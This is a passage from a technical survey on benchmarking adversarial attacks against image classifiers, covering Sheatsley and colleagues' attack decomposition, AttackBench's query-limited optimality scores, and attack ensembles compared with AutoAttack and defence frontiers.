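How much two attacks differ also depends on the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how reliable the gradient is by the average cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations with the same budget. If both attacks change every pixel by ε, but in opposite directions for a fraction q of the pixels, the cosine is 1 − 2q, or 0.5 when q is a quarter. A low value means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the loss is highest.

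Adversarial training may make perturbations more alike. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, all three kinds lay mostly within the same 250 of the 3,072 directions, while on an ordinary network they spread over many more. Nicholson and Emanuele attacked only an undefended network, so their 99.4% result may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

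## Comparing attacks at equal cost (2022–2026)

Two attacks with the same norm and perturbation budget can use very different amounts of computation. FGSM computes one gradient per image, while Carlini and Wagner computed 200,000 for each image and target when they compared loss functions. A smaller perturbation could therefore come from a better algorithm or from a longer search. Since 2022, three benchmarks have been designed to measure or limit the computation an attack uses.

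### Taking attacks apart

Sheatsley and colleagues divide an attack into a surface, the information used to choose which way to move the image, and a traveller, the procedure that moves it. Every surface starts from the Jacobian, which a loss function or a rule such as JSMA's saliency map or DeepFool's projection turns into one number per feature.

A last step adapts those numbers to the norm. For the three-feature classifier f = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.9, the score falls fastest along (−4, +2, −1). An ℓ∞ attack keeps only the signs, (−1, +1, −1). An ℓ2 attack scales the vector to length 1, which gives (−0.87, +0.44, −0.22). An ℓ0 attack keeps only the entry largest in magnitude, rescaled to give (−1, 0, 0).

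The traveller has three settings: whether the attack begins at a random point, whether it uses Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable, and which optimiser takes the steps. The well-known attacks fit the scheme as follows:

| | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | None | Logit difference plus distance | Cross-entropy |
| Rule applied to the derivatives | Saliency map | Projection onto the boundary | None | None |
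| Norm | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| Random start | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tanh variable | No | No | Yes | No |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps | Plain gradient steps | Adam | Plain gradient steps |

Sheatsley and colleagues allowed four losses and three rules (counting "none" as an option in each), three norms, four optimisers, and yes or no for each of the other two settings. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, only eight of which were existing attacks.

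Sheatsley and colleagues simplified JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit their comparison, so their results don't describe the original versions. Their JSMA has no target class and alters one feature per step, where the original altered two. They left out the Carlini–Wagner attack's binary search for the constant c because they judged that it took too much computation.

### The best-of-all envelope

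To judge an attack without knowing the true minimum distances, Sheatsley and colleagues compared it with all the others. At each budget, they took the accuracy left by whichever attack lowered it most. Joining these values gives an envelope that lies on or below every attack's robustness curve. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and the envelope, so smaller is better. The budget can include computing time:

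budget = perturbation size + θ × time

When θ = 0, only the perturbation counts. Raising θ penalises slow attacks more heavily. None of the 576 attacks matched the envelope at every budget.

The envelope is unnecessarily restricted to one attack for all images at a given budget. Suppose attack A fools one image at distance 1 and another at distance 3, and attack B does the reverse. At a budget of 2, each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so the envelope does too. Later benchmarks use the best attack for each image separately, which would leave 0% in this example.

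### Why DeepFool looks excellent and still fails

Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked the attacks in a more traditional way, by the smallest budget at which accuracy on MNIST fell below 1%. Each norm had 192 attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps. The budgets are on a normalised scale:

| Norm | Best combination | Existing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.10 | JSMA 0.17 (30th) |
| ℓ2 | 0.12 | Carlini–Wagner 0.24 (69th); DeepFool and FAB never got below 1% |
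| ℓ∞ | 0.22 | APGD with the DLR loss 0.24 (17th); BIM 0.28 (40th); PGD 0.29 (49th) |

Thirty-three ℓ0 attacks, including JSMA, needed a budget of 0.17 or less, and the next one needed 0.60. This gap matters more than JSMA's rank. The attacks beyond the gap began at a random point, which changes a large share of the pixels before the search starts. Within the leading group, JSMA's saliency map made it less effective, since using DeepFool's rule or no rule almost always worked better.

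The best ℓ2 combination used APGD's optimiser and the DLR loss, with no random start and no tanh change of variables. It needed half of Carlini–Wagner's budget, but the Carlini–Wagner attack was not at full strength because it was run without its binary search.

DeepFool looked like one of the best attacks on the accuracy curve, because accuracy dropped almost vertically at a very small budget. Yet it failed the 1% test, and Sheatsley and colleagues could not explain why. The two measures can disagree because the 1% test depends entirely on the hardest images. Suppose one attack fools 98% of images at a distance of 0.1 and never fools the rest, while another fools every image but only at 0.3. Up to a budget of 0.5, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.108 for the first attack and 0.3 for the second. The first attack is much better on nearly every image, but only the second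 passes the test.

In the full rankings, DeepFool's rule with Adam in place of plain gradient steps passed the test at a budget of 0.16, well below Carlini–Wagner's 0.24. DeepFool's problem was therefore probably how far it moved rather than the direction it chose.

These rankings don't carry over well to other settings. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any other dataset. Even the choice of loss mattered less than its long history suggests, since using no loss was better in 47% of the significant comparisons of losses.

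### AttackBench's query limit

Cinà and colleagues built a benchmark, AttackBench, to test attacks as people actually run them. It covers 102 implementations from six software libraries and from the attacks' original designers. The researchers ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks.

Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass. An attack that computes one gradient per step can therefore run for 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper reports every image as correctly classified and returns a gradient of zero, so the search can't progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found during the run. This avoids a flaw that Pintor and colleagues had found in PGD code, which returned the last point even when an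 earlier one was better.

For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, AttackBench doubles ε until the attack succeeds, or halves it until the attack fails, and then narrows the interval by binary search. With ten rounds, PGD can run for only about 100 steps at each value of ε.

### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. These distances give a best-of-all robustness curve, and the score shows how close one attack's curve comes to it:

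score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-of-all curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-of-all curve. An attack that finds no adversarial examples scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, usually written as 100%.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest distances in the pool are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4, and A* is the average distance, 2.5. Another attack finds distances of 1, 3, 3 and 6. The area is measured only up to ε₀, so the 6 counts as 4, and A is (1 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.75. The score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%.

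The attack made two errors here, but only the one on the second image lowered its score. The hardest image always counts as ε₀, so an attack that failed on it altogether would also have scored 83%.

That image still affects the scale. If its smallest distance were 10 instead of 4, and the attack found a distance of 12, the score would rise to (10 − 4.25)/(10 − 4), or 96%, with no improvement on the other three images. One very robust image can push every attack's score towards 100%. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean the perturbations are 7% too large, and scores on different networks are not strictly comparable.

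### Scores on CIFAR-10

Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one was undefended, one had a certified defence, one was trained to generalise to unseen attacks, one hid its gradients, and one was adversarially trained with extra data. The table gives ℓ2 scores as percentages, and its last column gives the number of queries per image on the undefended network.

| Attack and software | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Hidden gradients | Adversarially trained | Average | Queries |
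|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 2,000 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 | 1,990 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 1,998 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 2,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 402 |
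| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 161 |
| FGSM (ℓ2 version), Foolbox | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 60 |

Many attacks stop far below the query limit. DeepFool's original code used 28 queries per image on the undefended network and scored 67.2, the same as the Foolbox version. FGSM used 60 queries, most of them to search for a suitable ε, and scored 45.5. DeepFool is therefore the better choice for an attacker limited to a few dozen queries on an undefended network, although its average score ranks near the bottom.

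That average also obscures DeepFool's score of only 0.9 on the network with hidden gradients. DeepFool found an adversarial example for every image there, so the low score must mean that its perturbations were enormous. A misleadingly small gradient makes it overestimate the distance to the boundary and step much too far. FAB, which uses a similar projection, scored 1.4 or less on the same network in two of its three versions.

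The same collapse explains a surprising result under ℓ∞, where FGSM averaged 62.9 and DeepFool 46.8. DeepFool led on the undefended network, 67.0 to 56.2, which agrees with the original 2015 comparison. Its average fell below FGSM's because of two of the defended networks. On the one trained for unseen attacks, DeepFool scored 27.0 and FGSM 62.1, and on the one with hidden gradients, DeepFool scored 0.9 and FGSM 51.8. AttackBench also helps FGSM by trying about 20 values of ε for each image, which largely protects it from overshooting.

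Other old attacks did well under ℓ∞. BIM, from 2016, averaged 94.6, three points below the best attack, a targeted version of APGD. BIM's earlier reputation as a weaker attack may have come largely from running it for only 10 or 20 steps.

### How DDN and FMN search

DDN and APGD tied for the highest ℓ2 score. DDN runs a single search and adjusts the radius (the distance from the original image) after every step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack repeats its whole search for each value of c.

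In the three-feature example, the boundary is 0.306 away. Suppose the radius starts at 0.5 and changes by 20% at each step. It shrinks to 0.4, 0.32 and then 0.256, which is too short, so it grows to 0.307. This fifth radius is just past the boundary and within 1% of the minimum. On a neural network, the search takes longer because the attack also has to improve the direction at the same time.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It stores the smallest successful perturbation, shrinks the radius towards that size after a success, and expands it after a failure. FMN averaged 90.8 under ℓ2.

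Nearly all the top attacks in AttackBench rescale or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine how far the image moves. Most also take smaller steps as the search goes on. Few use Adam, although Sheatsley and colleagues found it to be the best optimiser. The two findings may be compatible, because Adam also adjusts for gradient size and would add less to an attack that already does this.

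### Does the limit disadvantage Carlini–Wagner?

Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to 2,000 queries, including those used to choose c. This allowed about a thousand gradient computations, a small fraction of the number its designers used.

The cut seems to have lowered scores only slightly on some networks. On the undefended network, two of the versions in the table scored 95.5 and 96.0, compared with 98.0 for DDN. Both came within about two points of DDN on the adversarially trained network but trailed it by more than 30 points on the certified one. A short search for c probably works when one value suits most images and fails when the best values vary widely between images, as they did for MNIST digits.

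The limit doesn't explain everything. With the same number of queries, the CleverHans version scored 95.2 on the network trained for unseen attacks, while the AdvLib version scored 81.3. Under ℓ∞, where the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 62.5, AdvLib's version stopped after about 600 queries on that network and scored 0.6, although it fooled every image.

AttackBench does not show how the Carlini–Wagner attack would rank with its usual settings. The best-of-all curve also comes from runs of at most 2,000 queries, so a full Carlini–Wagner search might find adversarial examples closer to the original inputs than any in the pool. The low scores are good evidence that the attack is inefficient, but not that it is inaccurate when given enough time.

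### One attack, several versions

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. Under ℓ2, BIM averaged 88.3 in Foolbox and 22.6 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). On the network trained for unseen attacks, it scored 95.0 in Foolbox and 0.7 in ART, so a researcher using the ART version would have measured that network as far more robust.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to default settings. Under ℓ1, APGD averaged 90.9 with its original code and about 26 in ART, whose version makes five random starts instead of one. Extra starts normally strengthen an attack, but here they weakened it because they used up the fixed number of queries before it had tried the smaller values of ε.

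On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2 under ℓ2, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version uses DLR loss. The different losses can't be the whole explanation, because the original scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 92.9 to 90.8.

A few published scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and never computed a gradient. The 5.2% of images on which it succeeded were presumably ones the network already got wrong. Such an attack should score 0, but its ℓ∞ score is 66.0, higher than FGSM's. Middling scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore doubtful, including some for the CleverHans and TorchAttacks versions of Carlini–Wagner. DDN's scores are more reliable, since the Foolbox version succeeded on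 every image against all five networks.

### Building an ensemble within a query budget

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, which suggests combining several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks. Their pool of seven minimum-norm attacks includes DDN, FMN and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are not in the pool.

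They first ran every attack on 17 defended networks, using 1,000 images for each, and recorded the best distance found so far after every 10 queries. An attack could also have extra runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes and, in most cases, others from random starts.

The ensemble starts empty. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000, would raise the ensemble's average optimality score. It chooses the option with the largest gain per query. For example, it would choose 200 queries that add 2 points over 600 queries that add 3. It stops when the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, so each larger ensemble extends the smaller one.

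Under ℓ2, the algorithm never selected DDN, the joint winner in AttackBench. The 4,000-query ensemble consists of ALMA, a primal-dual method called PDGD, and two versions of APGD with different losses. An attack adds nothing to an ensemble if the others already find equally small perturbations. The results also depend on the choice of networks. ALMA had beaten DDN on AttackBench's undefended and adversarially trained networks, but scored only 37.6 on the one with hidden gradients.

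### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks they had not used to build them, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The average scores differed by less than 0.4 points from those on the original 17, so the choices were not just tuned to particular defences.

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one ε and doesn't return minimum distances. To draw a curve for it, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles by average score over the 13 networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

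| Norm | AutoAttack score | Ensemble score | At least as good, whole curve | At least as good, standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 |

Under ℓ2 at the standard ε, the ensembles lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Even the 4,000-query version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks.

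Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences are designed for, the two measures give different results. The ensemble has the better curve on ten networks, but AutoAttack is 0.2 points stronger on average at the standard ε. The comparison at a single ε is probably fairer to AutoAttack. Robustness curves often fall steeply and then level off. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. The ensembles were also built to do well on the whole curve instead of at a single ε.

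The amount of computation is harder to compare. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it needed 192 queries per image on the weakest network under ℓ∞ and 6,691 on one of the strongest. These figures are for one ε, and a curve requires many. An ensemble's budget is fixed in advance and covers the whole curve.

### Robustness curves that cross

Plotting accuracy against attack budget can also change which defence looks better. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and one that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the Maini network kept 58.9% accuracy and the Wang network kept 70.3%. At larger budgets the curves cross, and the Maini network is more robust.

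Such changes are common. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places. However, they found only one pair whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard ε, so most of the ℓ∞ changes must have happened at smaller budgets. At very small budgets, a ranking mainly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, so some reordering is expected.

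Scionis and colleagues introduced a defence frontier to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, the frontier takes the largest distance that any defended network achieved under the ensemble. A network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier's. Suppose network A has distances of 1 and 3 on two images and network B has 2 and 1. The frontier's distances are then 2 and 3, which average 2.5. A averages 2 and scores 80%, while B averages 1.5 and scores 60%.

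As the example suggests, the area under a complete robustness curve is the average distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Every network on a given dataset and norm is divided by the same frontier, so this score ranks networks in the same order as average distance. Like the average that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated with DeepFool, it loses information about fragile images, although it uses much better distances.

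It also replaces the choice of ε with the choice to weight every budget equally, up to the largest distance in the data. Under ℓ2, Maini and colleagues' network scores 60.4 and Wang and colleagues' scores 59.5, although the two are 11 points apart at the standard budget. Someone who cares only about small perturbations would still prefer Wang and colleagues' network.

### Scores that depend on the pool

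All of these scores depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack in the pool found a closer adversarial example for any image, but closer ones could still exist. Carlini and colleagues' exact solver had often found much closer examples than a strong attack did. Adding a better attack to the pool can also lower the scores of the existing ones.

A weakness shared by every attack in the pool would not show up. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and acknowledge that their ensembles are unreliable against defences that hide gradients. AutoAttack is partly protected because it includes Square Attack.

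The same limit applies to a shortcut they propose for testing new defences. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, they recommend rejecting the new defence without further tests. This saves two-thirds of the queries, and running them could only lower the new defence's curve. But the older defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new defence's curve.
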